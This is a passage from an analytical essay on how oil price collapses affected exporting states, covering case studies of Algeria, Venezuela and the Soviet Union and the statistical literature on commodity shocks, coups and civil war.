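The rule's success in sorting the countries deserves some suspicion, because it comes partly from where Vlaskamp drew the lines. He set the patronage threshold at 0.75 because the scores had a gap there and because four of the five countries above it had become unstable. Researchers who use this method accept such adjustments, but outcomes that helped to choose the rule can't also test it independently. The slump of 2014–16 could provide an independent test, and he suggests that someone try it.

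The sample is also thin, because the 29 countries cover only nine of the 16 possible combinations of the four yes-or-no conditions. For the other seven, the version of the method he used assumes whatever results produce the simplest rule.

Gabon, one of two countries that break the pattern, became unstable without meeting any of the political conditions. Vlaskamp argues that scholars usually describe it as an extreme case of patronage and that V-Dem scored it surprisingly low. He may be right, but his country histories also describe patronage systems in Egypt and Indonesia, which stayed stable. If all three countries moved into the patronage group, five of its seven members would be unstable (71%), below the 75% he treats as the usual minimum.

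Iran had the conditions for instability, but he judged it more stable in 1989 than in 1980. He explained that the new Islamic government had crushed its rivals by 1982, before the worst of the slump. This is reasonable, though it relies on repression, which isn't one of his conditions.

Algeria is a more serious problem, because the paper is inconsistent about it. The text and the results table place it among the countries with low oil income per head and high dependence, but the table that sorts countries by combination leaves it out of that group. If the sorting table is right, the public-services group consists of Iran, the Soviet Union and Tunisia. Only two of those three became unstable, or 67%, which is again below the minimum, and Algeria becomes another case that the rule can't explain. The sorting table also gives every combination a perfect score of 0 or 1. Those scores could be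 right only if Algeria and Gabon had stayed stable and Iran had become unstable, but the rest of the paper reports the opposite for all three.

Vlaskamp's judgment about oil's role is also hard to check. He calls Nigeria's 1983 coup unrelated to oil in one place and traces it to the fight over shrinking oil money in another. He leaves out the fall of Norway's government in May 1986 over a petrol tax meant to replace lost oil revenue, on the grounds that losing a confidence vote is normal in a democracy. Several of the events he counts date from the early 1990s, when one-party governments were under pressure in many countries, and he has no comparison group of countries without oil.

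His economic condition holds up better than his three political ones, since it describes countries with large revenue gaps and little saved to fill them. Still, seven of the 18 such countries avoided instability caused by oil. The political conditions are plausible guesses that nobody has yet tested on new cases.

### Algeria, October 1988

The National Liberation Front (FLN) led Algeria's war of independence and ruled from 1962 as the only legal party. It spent oil revenue on state industries and free schooling and health care. Most Algerians worked in the public sector, according to Vlaskamp, and a small elite took a large share of the country's wealth.

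Algeria had little foreign currency in reserve when oil prices collapsed. The CIA's classified *International Economic & Energy Weekly* (1986) forecast in January that oil at $15 a barrel would cost Algeria a net $2.8 billion in the first year, slightly more than all its foreign reserves excluding gold. The government responded with austerity and privatized state companies, many of which went to members of the elite. Mass layoffs followed, at a time when the population was young and growing fast.

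Riots broke out in Algiers on 5 October 1988, 27 months after oil prices reached their low, and spread to other cities. President Chadli Bendjedid declared a state of siege, and soldiers fired on the crowds. The official death toll was 159, and other estimates reached about 500.

The FLN survived the riots but gave up its monopoly on power. Protests that had begun over economic hardship had turned into demands for an end to one-party rule, and the government hoped it could win a free election. A new constitution in February 1989 allowed other parties. The Islamic Salvation Front (FIS), an Islamist party, won the local elections of June 1990. In the first round of the parliamentary election, on 26 December 1991, it won 188 of 430 seats. The army intervened the following month, Bendjedid resigned, and the authorities cancelled the second round. The civil war that followed lasted until 2002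 and killed at least tens of thousands of people.

The loss of oil revenue explains the riots better than it explains the war. It led to the cuts and layoffs, which explain much of the rioting. The war came more than three years later, after the FLN held elections and the generals cancelled them. Different decisions could have led to a quite different outcome, even with the same budget.

### Caracas, February 1989

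Venezuela entered the slump with South America's most stable democracy and a better reserve position than Algeria. The CIA forecast that oil at $15 would cost it a net $5.4 billion in a year, or 58% of its reserves. At that rate, the reserves alone would have covered the loss for about 21 months.

Labour unions and business elites in Venezuela opposed reform, so its governments put it off and borrowed, while inflation and unemployment rose. Carlos Andrés Pérez, who had been president during the boom of the 1970s, took office again on 2 February 1989. Two weeks later he announced an austerity package tied to IMF loans.

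Petrol prices went up on Sunday 26 February. The government had allowed bus operators to raise fares by 30%, but on Monday morning commuters in Guarenas, a town east of Caracas, found many drivers charging more than that. Protests there turned into riots and looting, which spread to the capital the same day and became known as the *Caracazo*. Pérez suspended civil liberties and sent in the army. The official death toll was just under 280, while Vlaskamp writes of hundreds and possibly thousands.

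Oil prices had been low for three years by then, but the riots began within a day of the petrol price rise. As in Algeria, people rebelled when the government passed the loss on to them, not when the revenue disappeared. In Caracas, the loss reached millions of people at once.

Pérez stayed in office another four years, but parts of the army and the elite had lost faith in the political system. Soldiers tried to overthrow him twice in 1992, the first time under Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez, and he left office in 1993 after he was impeached. Chávez won the presidency five years later, and Venezuela's much deeper collapse after 2013 began under his successor.

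Nearby Trinidad and Tobago also combined a loss of oil income with austerity and free elections. Voters gave the opposition 33 of the 36 seats in parliament in 1986. In 1990 a small Islamist group took the prime minister hostage, and looters emptied shops in the capital, but the democratic system survived. Vlaskamp thinks the main difference from Venezuela was that Trinidad's elites never turned against democracy. That explanation nearly restates the outcome, although the 1986 election may have helped democracy survive by letting angry voters remove the government.

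### The governments that stayed in control

If reserves determined which governments got into trouble, the CIA's forecasts should have identified those governments in advance. The table compares the CIA's estimates for $15 oil with Vlaskamp's assessments. That price was realistic, since American refiners were paying less by the summer of 1986.

| Country | Forecast net loss in the first year | Share of foreign reserves | Months the reserves would last | Unstable partly because of oil? |
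|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | $0.7 billion | 16% | 75 | No |
| Venezuela | $5.4 billion | 58% | 21 | Yes |
| Algeria | $2.8 billion | 102% | 12 | Yes |
| Mexico | $4.6 billion | 102% | 12 | Yes |
| Egypt | $1.1 billion | 120% | 10 | No |
| Ecuador | $0.7 billion | 125% | 10 | Yes |
| Indonesia | $6.1 billion | 125% | 10 | No |
| Nigeria | $6.0 billion | 735% | Less than 2 | Yes |

Malaysia and Nigeria, at the two extremes of reserve cover, fared as one would expect. Among the countries in between, reserves did not predict stability well. Indonesia and Egypt stayed stable with about half as much cover as Venezuela, which did not.

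Indonesia began adjusting in the early 1980s, when oil prices started to slip. President Suharto's government rebuilt the tax system, froze wages, cut subsidies and imports, and devalued the currency. After the 1986 collapse it introduced further reforms to reduce its dependence on oil, and foreign investment rose sharply. Indonesians therefore bore the loss over several years, while Venezuelans bore much of it in a single package. But Suharto also ran a military-backed dictatorship that brutally suppressed opposition, so this comparison can't show that acting earlier would by itself have prevented unrest in Caracas. Suharto lost power in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis.

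Saudi Arabia could adjust slowly because it had saved a great deal before its oil revenue fell by 72% between 1980 and 1986. The CIA estimated its 1985 external deficit at $18 billion and put its liquid reserves at $70 billion, enough to cover nearly four years of deficits at that rate. The government delayed or abandoned some development projects and took care not to disrupt its citizens' welfare. Kuwait aimed its spending cuts at foreigners and quickly dropped a plan for new charges and taxes when the public objected.

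Egypt lacked Saudi Arabia's savings and Indonesia's reforms, but it received American aid because of its 1979 peace treaty with Israel, and in 1991 the United States and its allies forgave half of its debt. Angola's government was fighting a civil war, and people in the cities it controlled lived increasingly off the black market. The government faced little open opposition, partly because its security forces jailed critics and partly because many people feared the rebels more than they feared the government.

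In *Will oil price crash destabilize petro-states?*, a master's project at the University of Hong Kong, Lam, Wan and colleagues (2016) argue that either strong reserves or timely diversification is enough for an oil exporter to survive a price crash. They base this on five countries, with Saudi Arabia as the example of reserves and Indonesia of diversification. Egypt and Angola had little of either, yet their governments survived. Foreign support and repression also kept governments in power, but did little to help citizens with the lost income.

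### How often oil busts bring governments down

Case studies tend to focus on governments that fell. Statistical studies count every country and year, including those in which nothing happened, and find much weaker effects.

Smith (2004) studied 107 developing countries in *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960–1999*. He found that governments with more oil wealth lasted longer and had fewer civil wars and protests, even after he controlled for repression. The 1986 oil price collapse had no statistically significant effect on regime survival or civil conflict in exporting countries. Smith suggests that leaders may have used boom revenue to build institutions and party organizations that could carry them through bad years.

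Some critics doubt the first of these findings. Hlavac (2010), in *Comment on Benjamin Smith (2004)*, objects that the study measured oil wealth as oil exports divided by GDP. Instability can raise that ratio by driving other industries away, so the causation might run the other way. Smith later returned to the question with Waldner, and their paper *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2021) found that the link between oil and long-lived autocracies disappears once the analysis corrects for survivorship bias, the error of studying only cases that lasted long enough to enter the data.

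These objections matter less for the finding about 1986. Unrest in Gabon or Ecuador did not cause the world oil price to fall, so reverse causation is hardly a problem there. But a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a moderate effect, especially when the test rests largely on one bust and a limited number of exporters.

*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) found that when a dictatorship's oil income rises, its risk of losing power to a rival autocratic group falls, while its chance of becoming a democracy stays about the same. If this also works in reverse, a bust should lead to more coups and palace takeovers without increasing the number of lasting democracies. Events after 1986 roughly fit this pattern. In Tunisia one strongman replaced another, and in Cameroon and Gabon the old rulers gave in to demands for multiparty elections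 and then won them.

#### Coups and civil wars

A larger group of studies uses swings in world commodity prices as natural experiments, since a small exporter can't cause them. In the best-known negative result, *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found that price shocks had no effect on new conflicts, even when the shocks were large and the countries were at high risk. Higher prices were associated with slightly shorter and less deadly wars. An earlier version (2011) also found little evidence that price shocks caused coups.

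Ciccone (2020), in *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak*, used the same data and reached the opposite conclusion about civil wars. The dispute is over how to measure a country's price shock. Bazzi and Blattman weighted each commodity by its share of the country's recent exports, which changes from year to year. Ciccone kept the shares fixed because exports can shift in response to the troubles a study is trying to explain. With fixed shares, a 10% fall in export prices raised the risk of a civil war starting by about two percentage points over three years, in a sample of 45 sub-Saharan African countries between 1980 and 2007.

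His reason for fixing the shares is convincing, but the result comes mainly from farm products. For minerals, metals, oil and gas together, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. By his estimate for the African countries, if these prices halved over three years, the risk of a new civil war would rise by about three percentage points in the third year. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of roughly two points to an increase of seven or eight, so by this measure oil busts could be harmless or quite dangerous.

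Some evidence even implies that an oil bust would make armed conflict very slightly less likely. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined 46 natural experiments and found no overall effect of commodity prices. For oil, however, a price rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) went with an increase in conflict of 0.010 standard deviations in producing areas. The usual explanation is that expensive oil is more worth fighting over but creates few jobs that might keep young men out of the fighting.

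Averages like this may hide differences between exporters. Nordvik (2019), in *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?*, reports that higher oil prices led to more coups in countries that pump mostly on land and fewer in countries that pump mostly at sea. He suggests that governments build large armies to guard oil on land, and that these armies can also overthrow them. Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei (2022), in *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation*, found the same pattern for armed conflict in 132 countries between 1962 and 2009. If falling prices reverse these effects, a bust is more dangerous for offshore producers than for onshore ones.

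A country already at war may be worse off when oil prices stay low, whatever its geology. *The Effect of Crude Oil Price Changes on Civil Conflict Intensity*, a study of 67 countries with conflicts between 1989 and 2019, found that long periods of low oil prices went with lower military spending, which went with more battle deaths.

These studies would largely miss the events in Algiers and Caracas. Most of the studies Blair and colleagues combined measure conflict at about the same time as the price change, and both riots came more than two years after the low point in prices. Ciccone looks back three years, but he counts only civil wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths in a year. The Caracazo wouldn't appear in his data, and Algeria's war started nearly six years after the price fell. The statistics are good evidence that oil busts rarely start civil wars quickly, but weaker evidence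 about riots or about governments that fall several years later.

#### The base rate

Vlaskamp's sample is the best available starting point for the slower effects. Falling oil income played some part in political trouble in 11 of the 29 exporters, or 38%. Going by his case histories, five of those 11, or 17% of the full sample, had lost their ruler or whole political system by the end of 1993 through something other than an ordinary election or impeachment: Algeria, Congo, Nigeria, the Soviet Union and Tunisia. Among the 18 countries with low oil income per head and high dependence, 61% had trouble linked to oil and 28% lost their ruler or system.

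Those percentages probably overstate the oil slump's effect, since some of these governments would have fallen anyway, and Smith could not detect any extra failures after 1986. A poor and highly dependent exporter in a long price slump therefore probably has a better-than-even chance of serious unrest or a coup attempt within a decade, and at most about a one-in-four chance that its government falls because of the slump.

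## Did falling oil revenue bring down the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union, a one-party communist state of fifteen republics with a centrally planned economy, dissolved in December 1991, about five and a half years after oil prices reached their 1986 low. Vlaskamp counts it among the 11 exporters that became unstable partly because of falling oil income. Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's market reforms in the early 1990s, made a much stronger claim in *The Soviet Collapse*, a lecture published in 2007. He argued that the price fall left Soviet leaders dependent on foreign loans to feed their cities, and that this dependence brought down the state.

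Soviet leaders had two money problems. They ran short of hard currency, which they needed because rubles could not pay for American grain, and they created far more rubles than there were goods to buy. Oil had much more to do with the first problem than the second.

### Gaidar's argument, from grain to loans

Gaidar's argument runs as follows:

1. From the 1960s to the late 1980s the state obtained about 65 million tons of grain a year from its farms and could not raise the amount, while the cities gained 80 million people.
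2. The government bought the missing grain abroad. In 1963 it spent a third of its gold reserves on 12 million tons. It later became the world's largest grain importer, buying more than Japan and China combined.
3. Foreign farmers wanted hard currency, and few foreigners wanted Soviet machinery, so the country paid mainly with oil and gas. Oil output in Western Siberia grew twelvefold in the 12 years after 1970. Premier Aleksei Kosygin used to phone the head of the region's oil company and ask for three million tons above the plan because the bread situation was awful.
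4. Saudi Arabia changed its oil policy in September 1985, prices collapsed, and the Soviet Union lost about $20 billion a year.
5. Its leaders avoided painful cuts by borrowing heavily abroad from 1985 to 1988.
6. In 1989 they tried to bring 300 banks together for one large loan, and only five were willing. That left Western governments, from which Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985, needed about $100 billion.
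7. Those governments would not lend to a state that used troops against protesters. Gorbachev therefore couldn't hold Eastern Europe by force in 1989, or the Baltic republics in 1991. In November 1991 the state's foreign trade bank reported that it had run out of hard currency.

According to Gaidar, the Soviet leaders had three alternatives to borrowing, and they could have lost power over any of them. One was to cut food imports by the full $20 billion, but he thought this would have meant rationing as strict as in the Second World War, and that the Soviet system would not have lasted a month.

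Soviet leaders could also have made their Eastern European allies pay for oil and gas in dollars instead of goods. That would have meant giving up what the Soviet Union had won in 1945, and a party leader who proposed it in 1985 would have risked his job. The CIA's *Implications of the Decline in Soviet Hard Currency Earnings* (1986) judged that large cuts in oil deliveries could undermine the allied governments' hard-won stability. Small cuts would have raised little money, since diverting 5% of the allies' oil to the West would have earned only about $1 billion over five years.

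The last alternative was to cut the arms industry, on which many Soviet cities depended entirely. It employed about 15 million people, a tenth of the labour force, according to *Gorbachev vs. Deng*, the economist Sergei Guriev's review of a book by the historian Chris Miller. Gorbachev and the head of the state planning agency expected to lose their posts if they cut the military budget. Hardliners from the army and the KGB, the security service, did try to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991.

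### What cheap oil cost in dollars

Some popular accounts date the fall in oil prices too early. Miller's 2014 Moscow Times article, *Russia Blames Oil Prices, Ignores Real Problems*, puts oil at $10 a barrel "by 1985", but it averaged $26.99 that year. This error places the price collapse before Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which also cost the government a great deal of revenue. The campaign began first, in May 1985.

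Soviet trade had weakened before the collapse. The hard-currency trade surplus fell from $4.4 billion in 1984 to under $1 billion in 1985, according to the CIA's *USSR* (1986). The country sold fewer weapons that year. It also sold less oil, partly because severe weather had disrupted production and pipelines.

The next table compares oil prices with Soviet trade and budget figures. Prices are yearly averages from the refiners' series. The export volumes come from Oil & Gas Journal's *Soviet Oil Exports Drop in Volume and Value* (1990) and its follow-up, *Soviet Oil Export Volume, Revenues Slide* (1991). They include oil sent to communist allies. The hard-currency figures are from *Soviet International Finance in the Gorbachev Era* (Neu, 1991), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The deficits are from *The Economy of the USSR* (1990), a joint study by the IMF,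 the World Bank, the OECD and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD).

| | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price, $ per barrel | 26.99 | 14.00 | 18.13 | 14.56 | 18.08 | 21.76 |
| Oil exports, million barrels a day | 3.33 | – | – | 4.10 | 3.69 | 3.17 |
| Hard-currency exports, $ billion | 27.5 | 26.8 | 31.3 | 33.4 | 35.2 | 36.9 |
| Hard-currency imports, $ billion | 26.3 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 35.4 | 42.6 |
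| Balance including services, interest and gold sales, $ billion | +1.3 | +5.8 | +10.1 | +5.4 | −0.2 | −7.1 |
| Budget deficit, % of GDP | 2.5 | – | over 8.5 | – | – | about 8 |

*The hard-currency figures for 1990 are projections.

The oil price nearly halved in 1986, but hard-currency exports fell by only 3% and passed their 1985 level the next year. The government responded by selling more oil to the West and cutting imports. It ran hard-currency surpluses until 1988 and did not run a deficit until 1989, when oil prices were rising.

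These figures make the Soviet position look somewhat better than it was, because the dollar lost much of its value against other currencies after 1985. About two-thirds of Soviet exports earned dollars, but the country had to pay for around 70% of its imports in other hard currencies, such as German marks. The CIA therefore expected Soviet purchasing power abroad to average 40% less in 1986–90 than in the early 1980s, though it didn't expect this loss to have a significant effect on economic growth.

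Gaidar's figure of $20 billion a year for the Soviet Union's loss is too high if he meant hard currency. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union sold about 1.3 million barrels a day for hard currency in 1986. Those sales would have brought in about $13 billion a year at the 1985 price of $28 for the Soviet mix of crude and refined products, and half as much at $14, a loss of less than $7 billion. Gaidar may have counted all Soviet oil exports, including those to allies. A price fall from $27.12 to $10.91 on 3.33 million barrels a day comes to about $20 billion a year, but most of that oil was not sold for hard currency.

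The smaller figure makes the leaders' choices look less desperate. Cutting food imports by $20 billion would have removed three-quarters of the country's 1985 hard-currency imports. The government cut total hard-currency imports by $3.1 billion in 1986, and a world grain glut made the food cheaper. Giving less to client states in the developing world was another option, which Gaidar leaves out. Neu found that the Soviet Union was giving them several billion dollars a year in hard currency or in exports they didn't pay for.

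### When the foreign loans ran out

Neu estimates that the Soviet Union's net hard-currency borrowing was only $0.8 billion from mid-1985 to the end of 1988, which contradicts Gaidar's claim that it borrowed heavily from 1985 to 1988. Its debt appeared to grow much faster when measured in dollars, partly because it owed marks and other currencies that were gaining value against the dollar. It also borrowed more from banks while repaying Western governments' export-credit agencies, so counting only bank loans would overstate its net borrowing.

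Net borrowing surged to about $10 billion in 1989. With shoppers angry about empty shelves and strikes spreading, the government began a crash programme of imports, and rebuilding after the 1988 earthquake in Armenia added to the bill. Recent reforms also allowed thousands of enterprises to trade abroad directly, whereas the foreign trade ministry had previously handled nearly all foreign trade. Annual hard-currency imports rose by $19.5 billion between 1987 and 1990, about three times the oil revenue the country had lost in 1986.

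Some of the newly independent enterprises bought more than they could pay for. The state's foreign trade bank held billions of dollars in Western banks but refused to rescue the enterprises, because reform was supposed to make them responsible for their own debts. Western suppliers therefore went unpaid, and the Soviet Union, which had a spotless payment record, began to look unreliable. Unpaid import bills grew from $0.5 billion at the end of 1989 to $5 billion a year later.

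Until the autumn of 1989 the Soviet Union borrowed on about the same terms as Belgium and Canada. By the following summer it could hardly borrow at all without a Western government's guarantee. In the second quarter of 1990 alone, Western banks reduced their loans by $4.6 billion, mainly by refusing to renew them. The Soviet Union was especially exposed because 42% of its bank debt, about $17 billion, was due within a year, so it could have faced a crisis even if its trade had balanced.

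Neu attributes the banks' retreat to the unpaid bills and political turmoil. The Soviet and Russian governments, for example, disagreed over which had the right to pledge Russian diamonds as security for a $1 billion loan. Political conflict was now making the financial crisis worse, which reverses part of the sequence Gaidar describes.

Gaidar was right that the Soviet Union ended up depending on Western governments, but this happened too late to explain everything he attributes to it. When communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in the second half of 1989, Soviet leaders could still borrow from banks, although Western governments had helped arrange some of the largest loans since late 1988. The argument fits the Baltic republics better, because Gorbachev had few lenders other than Western governments by January 1991, when Soviet troops used force in Lithuania. Gaidar says those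 governments made it clear that Gorbachev would not get his $100 billion if he continued.

### Why the ruble deficit grew

The Soviet Union was not a rentier state. Shinichiro Tabata (1989), in *Evaluation of Economic Performance under Gorbachev*, estimated that all foreign trade supplied 16.5% of government revenue in 1985. IMF economist Cheasty (1996) put levies on trade at 15% of Soviet revenue.

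Only part of this money came from oil. State trading organizations bought oil at low domestic prices and sold it abroad for more, but they also made large profits by selling foreign goods to Soviet buyers at high domestic prices. When the government cut imports to save dollars, it lost some of that income, so it could not easily solve its dollar problem without worsening its budget problem.

The next table gives Tabata's estimates for foreign trade and alcohol, with official totals.

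| Billion rubles | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from foreign trade | 59.1 | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| Tax on alcohol sales | 36.4 | 32.9 | 27.3 |
| Total official revenue | 376.7 | 390.6 | 419.5 |

Foreign-trade revenue fell back to its 1984 level in 1986, a drop of 5.2 billion rubles, or 1.3% of the previous year's total revenue. Alcohol revenue fell by 9.1 billion rubles in two years. Official total revenue still rose, largely because of an unexplained jump in a leftover category of income from state enterprises, so it is a poor guide to what the treasury collected.

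The anti-alcohol campaign was more sensible than its effect on the budget suggests. Soviet leaders had been planning one before Gorbachev took office, because drinking killed many men and reduced productivity. Guriev notes that the campaign raised men's life expectancy. It was expensive, but Miller overstated the cost in his 2014 article. He wrote that liquor sales fell by 80% in the first year and that the government lost 15 billion rubles in tax. Tabata's figures imply that the value of sales fell by 25% between 1984 and 1986, and that the tax loss was about three-fifths of Miller's figure.

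Miller argues, more importantly, that oil and alcohol together explain only part of the deficit. In an interview for the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Soviet Socialism with Chinese Characteristics?* (2017), he attributed at most a quarter of the budget's deterioration to oil. Guriev cites figures that support him, putting the loss of foreign-trade revenue at 2% of GDP and the cost of the alcohol campaign at about 1%. Miller's book puts the deficit at 2% of GDP in 1985 and 10% in 1990, so lower trade revenue would account for two of the eight percentage points. The deficit had already risen by about six points by 1987, and lower trade revenue could account for a third of that increase.

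Most of the rest came from decisions about spending and taxes. According to the budget study that Guriev cites, the causes were higher military spending, more public investment and lower taxes on enterprise profits. Gorbachev's "acceleration" programme put large sums into industry from 1986 on, but did not raise growth for long. Miller (2016) writes in *Looking Back a Quarter Century after the USSR's Collapse* that the programme caused the first decisive increase in the money supply.

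Food subsidies were another large cost. If the state paid a farm 5 rubles for a kilo of meat and sold it in shops for 2, it lost 3 rubles. If it then raised the farm price to 7 rubles and kept the shop price the same, it lost 5. In the autumn of 1990, the government raised farm prices in this way on a large scale. In January 1991, it also raised wholesale prices for industrial goods while keeping retail prices fixed. Sinelnikov-Murylev (1995), in *The State of Public Finance, Fiscal Policy, and the Budget in Russia*, names these decisions and growing social programmes as causes of the late Soviet budget crisis.

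Reform made money harder to control. A law introduced in 1987–88 gave state enterprises more control over wages and bonuses, but the state still covered their losses and fixed most prices. Managers could raise pay without selling more or better goods. The IMF, World Bank, OECD and EBRD considered it a serious mistake to relax controls on wages, trade and finance before enterprises had to cover their own costs.

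The government covered much of the deficit with new money. Soviet shops could not raise their official prices in response, so people with more rubles emptied the shelves, queued or turned to the black market. By 1991 inflation was disrupting food deliveries even to Moscow, according to Miller. The hunger that Gorbachev's advisers feared that spring therefore had partly domestic causes. More imported grain would have helped, but it would not have repaired the country's distribution system.

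### Gorbachev's choices and the republics

Gaidar and Miller agree that powerful groups prevented sensible cuts, but they disagree about how the crisis began. Gaidar thinks the loss of oil revenue created a crisis that the leaders were too weak to deal with. Miller thinks the military, farm and industrial lobbies had already made the budget unmanageable, because they controlled much of the Communist Party and could block reform from inside it. In his view, Gorbachev opened up politics mainly to weaken these lobbies, so his political reforms were a response to economic failure as well as a cause of what followed.

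Guriev finds this persuasive but incomplete. Soviet leaders also misunderstood basic economics, and Gorbachev was unwilling to use force against large protests in Moscow. The Chinese government suppressed the Tiananmen protests in 1989 and then imposed three years of austerity. Gorbachev had ruled out such repression, so he tried to keep living standards up with money he did not have. The need for Western loans can't fully explain his reluctance to use force, which may have been a moral choice.

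Guriev also draws on the historians Serhii Plokhy and Robert Daniels, who emphasize the republics. Each had its own leaders, and many had a strong national movement. Once local leaders saw that Moscow could no longer pay for their support or reliably suppress them, independence became more attractive. Russia's government, under Gorbachev's rival Boris Yeltsin, competed with the Soviet government for power. In August 1991, hardliners attempted a coup two days before Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty giving the republics more power. When the coup failed, the republics' leaders realized they could demand much more than the treaty offered.

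The fiscal crisis helped the republics to leave, but it does not explain why they wanted to. Budget deficits rarely break up a country, but the Soviet Union already had internal borders, a government in each republic and national grievances. The weakness of the central government could therefore lead to a split into 15 states, which it would not have done in a country such as Algeria.

Gaidar argues that falling oil revenue exposed weaknesses the Soviet system already had, which is much easier to defend than the claim that oil alone destroyed it. Saradzhyan (2016), in *The Soviet Collapse and Its Lessons for Modern Russia*, counts about a dozen long-term causes in Gaidar's book *Collapse of an Empire*, including ethnic divisions, the military lobby and the inefficiency of the planned economy. Gaidar also lists the alcohol campaign, the acceleration programme and the refusal to use unlimited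 force. A review in City Journal complained that he considered only economic causes. His short lecture can give that impression, but the book covers much more.

### Would the Soviet Union have survived at the old price?

If oil had stayed at $26.99 a barrel from 1986 to 1990, and the Soviet Union had sold a steady 1.3 million barrels a day for hard currency, it would have earned about $23 billion more over the five years. Soviet gas prices followed oil prices, and under the CIA's assumptions higher gas prices would have added roughly $7 billion. The total of about $30 billion is nearly two-thirds of the country's net hard-currency debt of $46 billion at the end of 1990.

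That much money could have postponed the loan crisis if the government had saved it. But Soviet leaders had spent the windfalls of the 1970s, and they faced even more demands in the late 1980s. The extra income would also have been smallest in 1990, when they needed it most. The actual oil price had recovered to $21.76 by then, so the old price would have brought in only about $4 billion more, including gas. The hard-currency deficit that year was $7.1 billion.

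By that time, old equipment and a shortage of pipes had reduced Soviet oil output. Oil exports fell by 14% in 1990, although the oil price rose that year, and in the first quarter of 1991 crude exports were about 45% lower than a year earlier. The decline in oil revenue during the country's last crisis was mainly due to this fall in volume, which a high world price could not have made up for, whereas the decline in 1986 was due to a price collapse.

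A return to the old oil price would have helped the ruble budget less. Recovering 2% of GDP in trade revenue would have lowered the 1990 deficit from 8–10% of GDP to 6–8%. In 1991, as the tax system collapsed, the deficit exceeded 30% of GDP, according to figures in Miller's book. More dollars might have helped indirectly. The government could have imported consumer goods and sold them at high prices, raising revenue and absorbing some of the excess rubles, an option the CIA described in 1988. The effect could have exceeded two percentage points of GDP, but it would hardly have been enough to stop the money printing while wages and subsidies kept growing.

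The evidence does not support the claim that cheap oil *caused* the collapse. Hard-currency earnings recovered within a year, most of the deficit had other sources, and the foreign debt crisis followed an import boom that began while the country still had good credit. Saudi Arabia lost a far larger share of its revenue in the 1980s and kept the same ruling family. With oil at $27 a barrel, the Soviet Union would still have had uncontrolled spending, unrest in the republics and a leader reluctant to use force.

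Cheap oil probably *hastened* the collapse, since $30 billion could have covered several years of imports at the margin and delayed the country's dependence on Western governments, though nobody can say by how long. A delay might have allowed Gorbachev to sign a new treaty with the republics, or given the lobbies longer to resist reform.

The best-supported claim is that cheap oil narrowed the leaders' choices. From 1986 Gorbachev had less money to import food and machinery or to compensate people who would lose from reform. The Soviet Union still had good credit and about $12 billion in Western banks at the end of 1985, so he could have used the next three years to bring spending under control. By 1991 he had few choices left. He needed Western governments' money to import food, could not safely cut the army's budget, and had little to offer the republics in return for staying.

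## How Venezuela went from a revenue fall to hyperinflation

Venezuela's government, like the late Soviet one, covered its deficit by creating money while trying to hold official prices down, and it eventually lost control of prices. *Hyperinflation* usually means that prices rise by more than 50% a month, a threshold the economist Phillip Cagan proposed in 1956. At that rate, something that costs 100 bolívars today costs almost 13,000 in a year. Venezuela crossed the threshold in December 2017. Early that year, Santos had written in *Venezuela* (2017) that the country was close to becoming the only oil-rich one ever to do so.

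### A boom budget with nothing saved

Oil earned about 95% of Venezuela's export income and paid for roughly half of government spending. During the boom that began in 2003, the government rapidly increased spending and the money supply while controlling prices and fixing the currency at an overvalued rate, according to Olivo (2023), in *Hyperinflation in Venezuela. An Analysis Based on Cagan's Conceptual Framework*. From 2003 to 2014 the money supply grew by an average of 57% a year, but inflation averaged only 29%. Oil paid for cheap imports, which kept prices down.

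President Hugo Chávez, who governed from 1999 until his death in March 2013, spent more than the oil boom brought in. In 2012, an election year, the wider public sector ran a deficit of well over 10% of GDP even though oil was above $100 a barrel. Much of the spending bypassed the budget. Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), the state oil company, paid for housing and food programmes directly, and a separate development fund spent oil money with little oversight. Restuccia (2018) found that the state's need for finance grew in recent decades mainly because of extraordinary transfers, mostly linked to unprofitable state companies. The central government's deficit before interest was not the cause, so the official budget alone would not have revealed the problem.

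Monetary financing also began well before the price collapse. A law passed at the end of 2009 let the central bank buy PDVSA's debt directly. By August 2010 the bank had confirmed that it was creating money for the company in return for about $1 billion in bonds, as Caracas Chronicles' *New Normal Chronicles* (2010) reported.

The government had almost no buffer. Its oil stabilization fund held a few million dollars, and most of its foreign reserves were in gold. It had also borrowed tens of billions of dollars from China and was repaying the loans in oil, so part of its exports brought in no cash.

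The exchange rate made all this worse. From February 2013 the main official price of a dollar was 6.3 bolívars, but by the end of the year the black-market price was about ten times higher. The government also introduced and dropped other official rates between these two. An importer who bought dollars at 6.3 could recover the whole cost by selling a tenth of them on the black market. The treasury got only 6.3 bolívars for most of its oil dollars. Unlike Russia, which let its currency fall with the oil price, Venezuela kept the 6.3 rate until 2016, so its revenue fell in bolívars as well as dollars.

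### From expensive oil to hyperinflation

The next table shows the collapse year by year. Oil prices are averages for Brent, the North Sea benchmark, and output is OPEC's estimate from outside sources. Imports, money and GDP up to 2018 are rounded central bank figures, and later GDP figures are IMF estimates. Olivo gives the inflation rates for 2015–2019 and 2021 and the money growth for 2018 and 2019. The 2020 inflation figure is from Iyer and Rodríguez (2021), in *Hyperinflation in Venezuela*.

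| Year | Oil price, $ | Crude output, million barrels a day | Goods imports, $ billion | Money growth, % | Inflation, % | GDP growth, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 109 | 2.4 | 57 | 70 | 56 | +1.3 |
| 2014 | 99 | 2.4 | 47 | 64 | 69 | −3.9 |
| 2015 | 52 | 2.4 | 33 | 101 | 181 | −6.2 |
| 2016 | 44 | 2.2 | 16 | 159 | 274 | −17.0 |
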